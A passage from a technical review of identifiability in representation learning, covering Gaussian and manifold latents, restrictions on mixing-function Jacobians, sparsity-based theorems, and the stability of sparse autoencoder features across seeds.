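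Klindt and colleagues also bound the error when training stops short of the optimum. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the outputs are exactly uncorrelated with unit variance, the mean squared error after the best rotation, summed over the latents, is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). An excess loss of 0.018 allows an error of 0.11 when ρ = 0.9, but 1.7 when ρ = 0.99. When the views are very similar, the bound is therefore informative only if the loss is very close to its minimum.

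### Testing the Gaussian condition

With synthetic Gaussian latents, LeJEPA's linear R² was above 0.999 for up to 2,048 latents. With 4,096 latents it dropped to 0.66, but increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 restored it to 0.999. InfoNCE did much worse in the same test, with an R² of 0.57 for 128 latents. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to the fixed width of the similarity function, since InfoNCE should also recover Gaussian latents in theory.

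They then varied the shape of the latent distribution, from heavy-tailed through Laplace and Gaussian to nearly uniform. Linear recovery was best with Gaussian latents for LeJEPA, InfoNCE and VICReg, which only decorrelates the outputs and fixes their variance. Recovery declined gradually as the distribution moved away from Gaussian in either direction, and with heavier tails it declined soonest for VICReg. Approximate linear recovery is therefore still possible in practice when the latents are slightly non-Gaussian, even though the exact guarantee is lost.

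Klindt and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a simulated robot arm with two joints, where the latents were the joint angles and the encoder saw only images. When they drew the angles from the Gaussian process, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.99. They also trained encoders on pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm towards targets. For these encoders, the R² for predicting the representation linearly from the angles was at most 0.50.

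The opposite prediction, from the representation to the angles, is closer to what a user would want, and it was less bad. With frames eight steps apart, the R² was 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other. The trajectories also broke several assumptions, since the angles were not Gaussian, one joint changed more slowly than the other, and angles can wrap around. The test therefore shows that recovery is worse on such data, but not how much of the loss is due to non-Gaussian latents.

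The two conditions used the same arm and rendering and differed only in the movements. Two learners in the same physical world could therefore learn different representations because they behave differently. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data with something close to a random walk, which would bring the latents closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

### Fixing the remaining rotation

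LeJEPA does not separate content from style either, because a rotation can mix any latents. *SplitJEPA* (2026) shows that sufficiently diverse pairs make it possible to determine which directions stay unchanged, and so to divide the rotated representation into content and style blocks.

*DSReg* goes further and recovers individual latents. No statistic of Gaussian latents can reveal a rotation, so the method looks at which observed variables each latent affects, a set that the paper calls the latent's dependency footprint. It searches for the rotation with the fewest active links between latents and observations. Take two Gaussian latents and the observations

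x₁ = z₁ + z₂² and x₂ = z₂

x₁ depends on both latents and x₂ on one, so there are three links. After any rotation that mixes the latents, both observations depend on both new variables, which makes four links. This result requires the nonlinearity. If x₁ were z₁ + z₂, rotating the latents by 45 degrees would give x₁ = √2 z̃₁ and x₂ = (z̃₁ − z̃₂)/√2, and there would still be three links.

The theorem assumes that no such cancellations occur and that no two latents have the same footprint, though one footprint may contain another. For example, lighting can affect every pixel while an object's colour affects only some. Under these conditions, the sparsest rotation recovers the latents up to order and sign.

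The white square violates the second condition if the observations are its two edges, because position and size each affect both edges. If the edges are treated as the latent variables instead, each has only one link to the observations. The method would therefore return the edges if position and size were Gaussian with equal variance. Like ICA, it finds the variables that satisfy its criterion, which here is sparse influence.

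DSReg estimates the links by regressing observations on the trained encoder's representation in small neighbourhoods, without changing the encoder. In simulations it recovered the latents almost perfectly when their footprints differed, even if one contained another. When two latents had identical footprints, it found the plane they span but not the separate latents, as the theory predicts. Varimax and a standard ICA algorithm left the same representations mixed, since they use only the distribution of the latents. For encoders trained on rendered images, DSReg matched a rotation fitted with the true latents as labels. All the tests used simulated or rendered data, and the method can work only if the encoder has already recovered the latents linearly.

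### Latents on spheres and tori

The angles of a two-jointed arm form a torus, because each angle returns to its starting point after a full turn. A camera's viewing direction is a point on a sphere. Adding independent noise to each coordinate would move the point off such a surface, so these latents fall outside the class in which the Gaussian is unique. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theory to them by letting the latent move randomly along the surface between the two views. The encoder's outputs must lie on the same surface as the latents and have the same distribution.

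Linear recovery then requires the ordinary coordinates to be the slowest functions of the latent, with no nonlinear function equally slow. On a circle, for example, the coordinates are cos θ and sin θ. If they have correlation ρ between views, the next slowest functions, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, have correlation ρ⁴. For Gaussian latents, the next slowest functions have correlation ρ², so nonlinear alternatives are easier to reject on the circle. Uniform distributions on spheres of any dimension and on suitably scaled tori also meet the requirement, and the latents are identifiable up to a rotation or reflection that maps the surface to itself.

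Nicollier and colleagues trained encoders on images from three simulated worlds: a robot with a Gaussian position, an object seen from a random direction, and the two-jointed arm with uniform angles. For each world, they tried three target distributions for the encoder's outputs. The table gives the R² for predicting the true latents linearly from the representation.

| World | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
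|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Sphere | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Torus | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target was the best in every row, but the last figure covers only the five successful runs out of ten. The other five averaged 0.597, perhaps because they encoded only one of the two angles. Their paired outputs were also less similar, so a user could have identified the failed runs without knowing the latents.

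The mismatch persists in higher dimensions, although a high-dimensional Gaussian concentrates near a sphere. For latents on a product of two spheres with 128 dimensions in total, the matching target gave an R² of 0.967, and the better of two Gaussian targets gave 0.795. With real data, the shape of the latent space may be unknown, and the choice of target is then an inductive bias. If two learners were trained on the same images of the arm, one with a Gaussian target and one with a torus target, their representations would generally not be linearly related, even if both optimised their objectives well.

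## Restrictions on the shape of the mixing function

A model trained only on separate images can still identify latent variables if the mixing function is simple enough. The impossibility theorem assumes an arbitrary mixing function, so it does not apply to linear ICA, which allows only linear functions. Newer theorems are meant to cover many more functions.

Most of these theorems restrict J, the Jacobian of the mixing function. Column j of J is the change in the image per unit change in zⱼ. The diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the squared rates at which each latent changes the image, and the off-diagonal entry for a pair of latents is zero if they change the image in perpendicular directions.

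| Mixing function | Condition on J | Identifiable from separate observations |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | JᵀJ = I | Independent non-Gaussian latents, up to order and sign |
| Conformal map | JᵀJ = λ(z) I | The same, up to one common scale |
| Orthogonal columns | JᵀJ is diagonal | Partial results |
| Volume-preserving | det J = ±1 | Not identifiable |
| Additive | Each column depends only on its own block of latents | The blocks, even if they are dependent |
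| Piecewise linear | J is constant within each piece | Gaussian mixtures, up to a linear map |

The table ignores constant shifts of the latents. Another family of theorems assumes that many entries of J are zero.

### A square that moves and grows

If the white square moves right by a small distance ε, a strip of width ε and height 2r turns white on the right and an equal strip turns black on the left. The area that changes is 4rε, so for a square of fixed size, equal shifts change the image by the same amount wherever the square is. Increasing the half-width r by ε moves all four sides outwards and changes an area of about 8rε. The same increase therefore changes about twice as many pixels when r is 0.4 as when it is 0.2.

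Nelson and colleagues blur the edges slightly so that the derivatives exist. Up to a constant factor, JᵀJ is then r times a diagonal matrix with entries 1 for position and 2 for the half-width r. (They give the second entry as 4, which does not affect the argument.) Measuring size as √2 r makes the two entries equal, so the mixing function is conformal. It preserves angles but stretches distances more for large squares, so it is not an isometry. We could re-express size so that resizing changed the image at a constant rate, but the rate for shifting would still depend on size.

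### Mixing functions that preserve distances

A mixing function is a local isometry if a small step in latent space changes the image by exactly the length of the step. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) restate a theorem from Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021). If the mixing function is a local isometry and the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, each with a connected range, then the latents are identifiable up to order and sign.

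The proof first reduces the problem to a linear one. Let A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a be the map that translates model a's latents into model b's. Since both mixing functions preserve distances, so does A, and its derivative at every point is an orthogonal matrix. This matrix might seem free to vary from point to point, as it would in a swirl, but it can't. Write Aᵢ for the derivative of A with respect to zᵢ, Aₖᵢ for the second derivative, and

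c(k, i, j) = Aₖᵢ · Aⱼ

Swapping k and i leaves c(k, i, j) unchanged, because the order of differentiation does not matter. Swapping i and j reverses its sign, because Aᵢ · Aⱼ is constant and so its derivative, c(k, i, j) + c(k, j, i), is zero. Alternating the two swaps, three times each, restores the original order but reverses the sign three times. So c = −c, and c must be zero. All second derivatives of A then vanish, so A is linear apart from a shift. Linear ICA then determines the latents up to order and sign, and the isometry fixes their scale.

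Real mixing functions are at best approximately isometric. Buchholz and Schölkopf measure the departure from isometry by Θ, an average of how far J and its inverse are from the nearest rotation. Among all models that fit the data, they choose the one whose unmixing function is closest to an isometry, and then apply linear ICA. For small Θ, they prove

MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²

where C does not depend on f. The proof uses a theorem about elastic solids: if no small part of a body is stretched much, the whole body has moved almost rigidly. The theorem doesn't provide a practical method, because finding the most isometric model is a difficult non-convex problem.

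### Latents with perpendicular effects

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, require only that the columns of J be orthogonal. Their motivation comes from causality. At a party, the speakers don't choose their positions to suit one another or the microphones, so each voice should affect the recordings in its own way. Directions chosen independently in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and independent mechanism analysis treats them as exactly perpendicular. It measures violations by

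C_IMA = E[ Σᵢ log ‖Jᵢ‖ − log |det J| ]

where Jᵢ is column i. The determinant gives the volume of the parallelepiped spanned by the columns, while the product of their lengths gives the volume of a box with the same side lengths. The two are equal only if the columns are perpendicular. Reordering the latents or re-expressing each one separately does not change C_IMA.

Suppose we observe only the square's edges, a and b, and position and size are independent and uniform with equal variance. C_IMA is zero for position and size because the edges are a rotation of them. Darmois's construction instead uses a and v as the latent variables, with b = v(1 − |a|). For positive a, the Jacobian's columns are (1, −v) and (0, 1 − a), with lengths √(1 + v²) and 1 − a, and its determinant is 1 − a. The log of the product of the lengths exceeds the log of the determinant by ½ log(1 + v²), and the same holds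 for negative a. Averaging this over v gives a C_IMA of 0.13, so a learner that requires C_IMA to be zero rejects Darmois's pair.

Gresele and colleagues prove that every Darmois solution has a positive C_IMA if the observed variables depend on one another. They also rule out the alternatives that rotate the factors through a Gaussian, but only when f is conformal. In simulations with five and seven sources, adding C_IMA as a penalty improved recovery, although the mixing functions were chosen to satisfy the assumption. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to data with more observed variables than latents, such as images.

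*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) proves identifiability for conformal maps. This is a stronger result than excluding two known families of false solutions, which does not prove identifiability. In three or more dimensions there are few conformal maps from a space to itself (rotations, scalings, shifts and inversions), so the proof resembles the one for isometries. The two-dimensional theorem requires latents on bounded intervals with densities bounded above and below. Uniform position and size meet this condition, so the theorem covers the square example even though its mixing function is not an isometry.

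For orthogonal columns in general, Buchholz and colleagues prove only a local result. No smooth deformation of the true f that leaves it unchanged near the boundary of the latent space can preserve both the data distribution and the orthogonality. Without the restriction on J, infinitely many such deformations would preserve the distribution. Other solutions may still exist that no such deformation can reach. For example, if two observations are independent standard Gaussians, their distance from the centre and their angle are also independent, and the map from polar coordinates to the observations has orthogonal columns too. Buchholz and colleagues consider such rotation-invariant data exceptional and conjecture that typical cases are identifiable. The 2026 theorem of Simon and colleagues guarantees full recovery under further technical conditions.

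Requiring the mixing function to preserve volume does not make the latents identifiable, even if the learner knows their distribution. Buchholz and colleagues compare volume-preserving maps to an incompressible fluid, which can be stirred in endless ways, and isometries to a solid, which can only turn and shift. Kim and colleagues used volume preservation successfully, but they also observed some of the sources.

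### Images that are sums of objects

An additive decoder gives each block B of latents its own contribution to the image:

f(z) = Σ_B f_B(z_B)

A block of latent variables could describe one object in a scene. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* that such blocks are identifiable even if they depend on one another.

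The idea is simplest with two latents in separate blocks. If a learned additive decoder reconstructs every image, then its mixed derivative with respect to ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ is zero. Writing the true latents as functions of the learned ones and applying the chain rule gives

0 = Σᵢ [ fᵢ″ (∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₁)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₂) + fᵢ′ ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑ₁∂ẑ₂ ]

Here f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If they are linearly independent, every coefficient must be zero, so (∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₁)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₂) = 0. Each true latent therefore depends on only one learned latent at each point. The pairing of true and learned latents is the same at every point if the training latents form a connected set and each block's decoder is injective. The independence condition excludes linear decoders because their second derivatives are zero.

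The position and size of a single square cannot be separate blocks, because the effect of shifting the square depends on its size. With two squares that never overlap, each square can be a block.

Additivity also allows a model to generate unseen combinations of block values. The learned contribution of each block equals the true one up to a constant image, and these constants cancel in the sum, so the decoder is correct for any combination if each block value occurred somewhere in training. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of two balls at varying heights, with a training set that left out all images with both balls in the upper half. They measured recovery with the rank-correlation version of MCC. The additive decoder scored 91.5% on the training region and 89.5% on the unseen region, compared with 70.6% and 73.7% for an ordinary decoder. Both decoders reconstructed the training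 images well.

When the balls could also move sideways, Lachapelle and colleagues removed the images in which one ball hid part of the other, because an additive decoder cannot represent occlusion. Decoders in real object-based models use masks to assign each pixel to an object, which makes them non-additive, so the theorem explains the success of those models only by analogy.

### Piecewise linear decoders

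Many neural networks are piecewise linear, because their units pass positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Kivva and colleagues prove in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) that if such a decoder is injective and the latent distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, the decoder is identifiable up to a linear map and a shift. The learner does not need to know how many components the mixture has or which one produced an image.

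Roughly, if two decoders fit the data equally well, then in a small region where both are linear, their latents differ only by a linear map and a shift. The density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. The same map and shift must therefore turn one model's entire latent distribution into the other's.

Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that this result is fragile because its assumptions are so flexible. Mixtures of Gaussians can approximate any distribution, and piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function. In particular, a piecewise linear function can approximate a swirl as closely as we like, and applying a swirl to Gaussian latents leaves their distribution unchanged. The true decoder and a completely different one can therefore produce almost identical data. They tested this by training a VAE that started from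 the true decoder, a piecewise linear approximation of a swirl. During training, the VAE moved away from the true solution and settled on a simple rotation of the data. Polynomial decoders have the same weakness, but isometries do not because they cannot approximate arbitrary functions.

### A plain autoencoder followed by ICA

Nelson and colleagues turn near-isometry into a practical method: train an ordinary autoencoder, then apply linear ICA to its latent space. Their theorem assumes independent non-Gaussian latents, perfect reconstruction, and a true mixing function and learned decoder that stretch or shrink small steps by a factor of at most 1 + δ. The encoder then recovers the latents up to a rotation and a shift, with an error of at most

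c √(2δ + δ²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the latent space and c depends only on its dimension. ICA then determines the rotation up to order and sign, with a somewhat larger error.

The guarantee weakens quickly as δ grows. At δ = 0.01, the square root is already 0.14. For squares with half-widths from 0.1 to 0.4, the formula √(R/R₀) gives a stretching factor of 2. The bound is then 1.7cΔ, which is uninformative unless c is small, so any success on such images goes beyond what the theorem guarantees.

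The researchers tested the method on four datasets, varying only the strength of weight decay, which limits how much the decoder stretches distances. The table shows modularity, or how far each learned latent encodes a single true factor (1 is perfect). BioAE is an autoencoder with special regularisation, and QLAE's latents take only discrete values.

| Dataset | Autoencoder | With ICA | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | BioAE | QLAE |
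|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

On average, the autoencoder with ICA scored higher than the three specialised methods with continuous latents, but it was clearly ahead only on Shapes3D, because its standard errors on the other three datasets were between 0.09 and 0.17. QLAE scored higher than the autoencoder with ICA on all four datasets, though on Falcor3D the difference was within the error. Adding ICA made almost no difference on MPI3D, the only dataset of real photographs.

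The researchers chose the best settings for each method by measuring modularity against the true factors. The scores therefore show what each method can achieve when labels are available for model selection, not what a user without labels should expect.

They also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large model trained to fill in hidden patches of microscope images of cells. These images vary between laboratories, microscopes and plates for non-biological reasons. The task was to distinguish cells with a disrupted gene from control cells on plates not used to train the classifier. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have unit variance.

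| Gene | Original features | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

For every gene, ICA gave the best result, but whitening alone accounted for more than half of the gain. ICA's rotation of the whitened data matters because the classifiers were decision trees, which split on one feature at a time. ICA also concentrated the information about the disrupted gene in fewer features. This is consistent with the researchers' view that ICA separates biological from technical variation. But nobody knows the true factors, so the test cannot show that ICA recovered them.

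### Do real data meet these conditions?

The best general argument that real mixing functions meet this restriction is Buchholz and Schölkopf's result that certain random functions become closer to isometries as the number of observed variables grows. Real images have many pixels, but their latents do not affect those pixels in random directions. Moving and resizing an object both change the pixels along its outline, and in the example of the square, these two effects were perpendicular only because the square is symmetric.

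Uneven lighting would break that symmetry. If a square straddles the boundary between a bright half and a dim half of the frame, the contributions of its left and right edges no longer cancel, so position and size no longer have perpendicular effects. Additivity still holds under uneven lighting, which only multiplies each pixel by a constant, but not under an unknown nonlinear camera response. The theorems about auxiliary variables allow any smooth invertible mixing function. Two learners that see the same scene through different sensors might therefore satisfy the assumptions of those theorems with the same latents, while only one of them satisfies a restriction on J.

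Some evidence suggests that moderate violations of orthogonality are tolerable. Gresele and colleagues mixed five sources with random networks, and deeper networks violated orthogonality more. The true solution still usually had a lower C_IMA than the Darmois solution. However, Zietlow and colleagues found that small changes to benchmark images drastically reduced disentanglement in VAEs, which also favour perpendicular effects.

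*Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) points out that data with a non-trivial topology, such as images of an object that can rotate 360 degrees, break the more basic assumption that a globally invertible map from ordinary coordinates can describe the data. It proposes defining disentanglement locally, by how each data point varies with small changes in the latents.

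Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their stretching condition is hard to test, and Buchholz and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine whether orthogonal columns describe real data. So far the restrictions hold best for simple synthetic images, and the weak result on MPI3D gives little reason to assume they hold for photographs.

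## Sparse influence between latent variables and observations

Several theorems rely only on which observed variables each latent factor can affect. They allow almost any smooth mixing function, as long as enough entries of its Jacobian J are zero everywhere. In images, for example, uneven lighting can stop two factors from having perpendicular effects, but it doesn't change which pixels each factor can affect.

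Researchers use the word "sparsity" for four different assumptions:

- Sparse activity: only a few latent variables are nonzero in each example.
- Sparse influence: each latent variable affects only a few observed variables.
- Sparse dynamics: each latent variable depends on only a few latent variables or actions from the past.
- Sparse change: only a few mechanisms differ between two datasets, as when an experimenter intervenes on one variable.

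None of these implies the others. For example, most kinds of object are absent from any one photograph, but an object that is present could affect any pixel.

### How a rotation destroys zeros

Suppose the white square's position p and half-width r, each measured from its mean, are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Three instruments measure the square's centre, its half-width and its right edge. The table gives the mixing matrix for two pairs of latent variables: position and size, and the rescaled left and right edges, e₁ = (p − r)/√2 and e₂ = (p + r)/√2.

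| Reading | p | r | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | 0 | 1/√2 | 1/√2 |
| Half-width | 0 | 1 | −1/√2 | 1/√2 |
| Right edge | 1 | 1 | 0 | √2 |

Both pairs fit the data equally well, but position and size need four links to the readings and the edges need five. Each row of the matrix is a direction in the plane and contains a zero only if it lies along an axis. The true axes line up with two rows. Turning the axes by 45 degrees lines them up with one row, and most other angles line them up with none. A learner that minimises the number of links, as DSReg does, therefore recovers position and size.

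If the left edge replaces the half-width reading, position and size need five links while the edges need only four, so the sparsest solution is the wrong one, even though the squares have not changed. Two learners that both minimise links could therefore disagree about the latent variables of the same scene because they have different instruments.

### The graph condition for nonlinear mixing

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) extends the idea to nonlinear mixing functions. It assumes structural sparsity, which means that for every latent variable, there is a set of observed variables for which it is the only latent variable that affects them all. The first three instruments meet this condition because the centre reading depends only on position and the half-width reading depends only on size. The second three don't, because position affects every reading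 that size affects.

The proof compares the true model with a learned one that fits equally well. By the chain rule, the learned Jacobian is JT, where T contains the derivatives of the true latent variables with respect to the learned ones. Suppose that each row of J varies enough between data points to span every direction its zeros allow, and that no systematic cancellations occur. Then:

1. If an observed variable depends on a true latent variable, it also depends on every learned variable behind that latent variable.
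2. Since T is invertible, we can pair each true latent variable with a different learned one on which it depends. The learned model therefore has at least as many links as the true model, and the sparsest learned model has exactly the same links after reordering.
3. If true variable k also depended on the partner of another variable l, then l would have to affect every observed variable that k affects. Structural sparsity rules this out.

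Each true latent variable therefore depends only on its partner, which is recovery up to order and componentwise functions.

The rows of the Jacobian must vary. For example, suppose three Gaussian latent variables are mixed linearly by a matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). This matrix satisfies the graph condition and has six links. But any covariance matrix of three observations also has a triangular factorisation, in which the first observation depends on one latent variable, the second on two and the third on three. This factorisation also has six links, but its latent variables are different. Linear mixing allows this because its Jacobian is constant.

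Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, extend the theorem to data with more observed variables than latent ones, such as images. They argue that more pixels make the graph condition easier to meet, since each latent variable needs only one suitable set of pixels. But more pixels don't help if a global factor, such as the brightness of the lighting, affects every pixel, because then no set of pixels can isolate an object's position from it.

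### Partial guarantees

When the condition fails, some separation is still possible. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares any two groups of observed variables. In the sparsest model, the learned versions of latent variables that affect both groups contain nothing from those that affect only one. Latent variables that affect only the first group also stay separate from those that affect only the second.

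There are other ways to isolate a single latent variable. One is to find an observed variable that depends on it and a set of observed variables that do not. Together, the variables in that set must depend on all the remaining latent variables. For example, in an image with one object in each half under a common light, a pixel on the left depends on brightness and the left object's position, and a pixel on the right depends on brightness and the right object's position. Comparing the two pixels isolates the left object's position, which structural sparsity could not do.

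The theorem does not assume that the latent variables are independent, but this example shows that it needs independence or a similar assumption. A learner could replace the left object's position with the sum of position and brightness, and the left pixel would still depend on only two latent variables. If position and brightness are independent, their sum is correlated with brightness, so requiring the learned variables to be independent excludes this solution.

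In the 2026 paper, Zheng and colleagues also compared sparse influence and sparse activity as training penalties. They added each penalty to three generative models and trained them on Shapes3D, Cars3D and MPI3D. Penalising the Jacobian, which encourages sparse influence, gave better average disentanglement than both the sparse activity penalty and no penalty in 16 of 18 comparisons. Most of the margins were smaller than the variation between the three seeds, so the evidence for sparse influence is consistent but weak.

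### Sparse dynamics, actions and classes

Links between latent variables over time can be sparse too. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a scene with a tree, a remote-controlled robot and a ball, where the latent variables are the objects' horizontal positions. The tree's position depends only on its own past. The robot's position depends on its own past, the control signal and the tree, because the robot can hit the tree. The ball's position depends on the past of all three objects. The method takes the images and control signals and searches for the model with the fewest links from past to present.

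Their graph condition again requires each latent variable to be the only one shared by some group of sets. Each set contains the causes of a latent variable, its effects, or the latent variables that an action affects. The tree is the only cause of the tree's position, the robot is the only variable that is both a cause and an effect of the robot's position, and the ball is the only effect of the ball's position. More generally, the condition holds if every latent variable affects its own future and no two affect each other in both directions. Actions alone can also satisfy it, for example if each of three actions affects a different pair of three latent variables.

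The theorem covers Gaussian latent variables whose means change while their variances stay fixed, which is the main case that the earlier theorem for the identifiable VAE excludes. But it assumes the graph condition, transitions that vary enough, and no effects between latent variables within one time step.

The model with the sparsest dynamics can also have the wrong latent variables. Suppose a spring joins two balls, and each ball's next displacement is 0.5 times its own current displacement plus 0.4 times the other's, plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. This model has four links between current and next displacements. The sum and difference of the displacements evolve separately, with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1, so they need only two links, and a learner that minimises links would choose them over the individual displacements. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism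 Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2024) gives a general version of this example. The theorem does not cover this example because the balls affect each other and the strength of the effect never varies.

This extended version also drops the graph condition and the restriction to exponential families. For any graph without effects within a time step, it derives which latent variables may remain mixed.

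In the original simulations, with ten latent variables and twenty observed ones, most of the competing methods had a high R² but a low MCC, so they had recovered the latent variables linearly without separating them. A suitable sparsity penalty raised the MCC. The penalty also helped on most datasets that violated an assumption, though less. It did not help when the dynamics varied too little over time.

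A class label can play the same role as an action. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) links each class to some latent variables, called concepts, and minimises the number of links. In the paper's example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "shell" and "ocean". If the effects of the classes vary enough, comparing the two classes ensures that the learned version of "predator" contains nothing about shells or the ocean. It may still contain something about sleek bodies, because sharks have both concepts and turtles have neither.

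To recover a concept individually, the learner needs a class that has it and a group of classes that lack it but together have every other concept. For "ocean", tortoises and cheetahs could form such a group. More concepts require more classes, but often fewer than the 2n + 1 auxiliary-variable values that some theorems require for n latent variables. For example, four classes can be enough for six concepts if each concept belongs to a different pair of classes. But if all dog breeds bark and have fur, comparing breeds cannot separate barking from fur.

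### Dictionaries with more latent variables than dimensions

The theorems so far need an injective mixing function, which is impossible for a smooth function if there are more latent variables than observed dimensions. Sparse activity offers a way around this. *From Flat to Hierarchical* formalises a common hypothesis about neural networks, in which a vector of m internal activations is

x = Dz

The matrix D, called a dictionary, has far more than m columns, and its columns are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each column is the direction of one latent variable, and only a few entries of z are nonzero at a time.

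Suppose z and z′ each have at most k nonzero entries and give the same x. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, then z = z′. The dictionary is therefore injective on such sparse inputs, although not on all inputs.

The learner must also find D. With k = 1, the data lie along lines through the origin, each in the direction of one latent variable. With k = 2, the data fill planes, one for each pair of latent variables that can be active together. The plane for variables 1 and 2 meets the plane for variables 1 and 3 in the line for variable 1. With unlimited noiseless data in which every pair occurs, a learner that gives D the correct number of columns must recover the true directions up to order and scale.

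A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to learn such a dictionary from a trained network's activations. Its encoder is usually one linear map followed by a threshold, and its decoder is D. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty), while others, called TopK, keep only the k largest. The true number of columns is unknown, and a single linear map may not find the right sparse code even when D is correct. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard SAEs failed to recover a synthetic tree of concepts whose directions overlapped within each level. An encoder that selected one direction at a time, subtracting that direction's contribution before selecting the next, preserved the tree's structure.

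### Do different seeds find the same features?

If the dictionary were identifiable and training found the optimum, SAEs that differ only in their random seed would learn the same columns, usually called features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes training as robust to two seeds at layers 2, 6 and 10. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports much less agreement with larger dictionaries and TopK. Paulo and Belrose matched features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

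In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replied with a study of 96 seeds. Using the same threshold, they compared only decoder columns and measured how often each feature reappeared in another run.

| Study | Network and location | Dictionary size | Share of features found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, sixth feedforward layer | 32,768 | 42% |
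| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, a feedforward layer | About 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | About 75% on average |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the networks, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. Within Pythia, agreement between runs fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

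Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE loss, which is not convex and has many local optima. If so, the best dictionary could be unique even though training rarely finds it. Gerasimov and colleagues offer evidence for a different cause. In GPT-2, about 10% of the features reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, but together these unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. The runs seem to have learned the same subspace but represented it with different directions.

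They reproduced this with a synthetic dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary violates the condition for unique sparse codes. Even a perfect optimiser might therefore not find the true directions.

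In GPT-2, more training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens. This plateau is consistent with the non-uniqueness explanation but could also reflect persistent local optima. Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity.

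*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) separates the two causes in a theorem. Two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if their losses approach the same limit, training approaches the optimum, and all optimal solutions have the same features up to order. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee either of the last two conditions. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of its features had a close match in the larger run. This comparison varies the amount of data rather than just the seed, but it shows how different two dictionaries with similar reconstruction can be.

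Agreement between training runs also depends on the restrictions built into the SAE. In GPT-2, with about 60 features active at a time, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features in SAEs with an L1 penalty reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK. But the L1 version explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, while TopK explained 89%, so the L1 version's stability may come from the penalty rather than from the directions that the network uses.

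## Interventions on single latent variables

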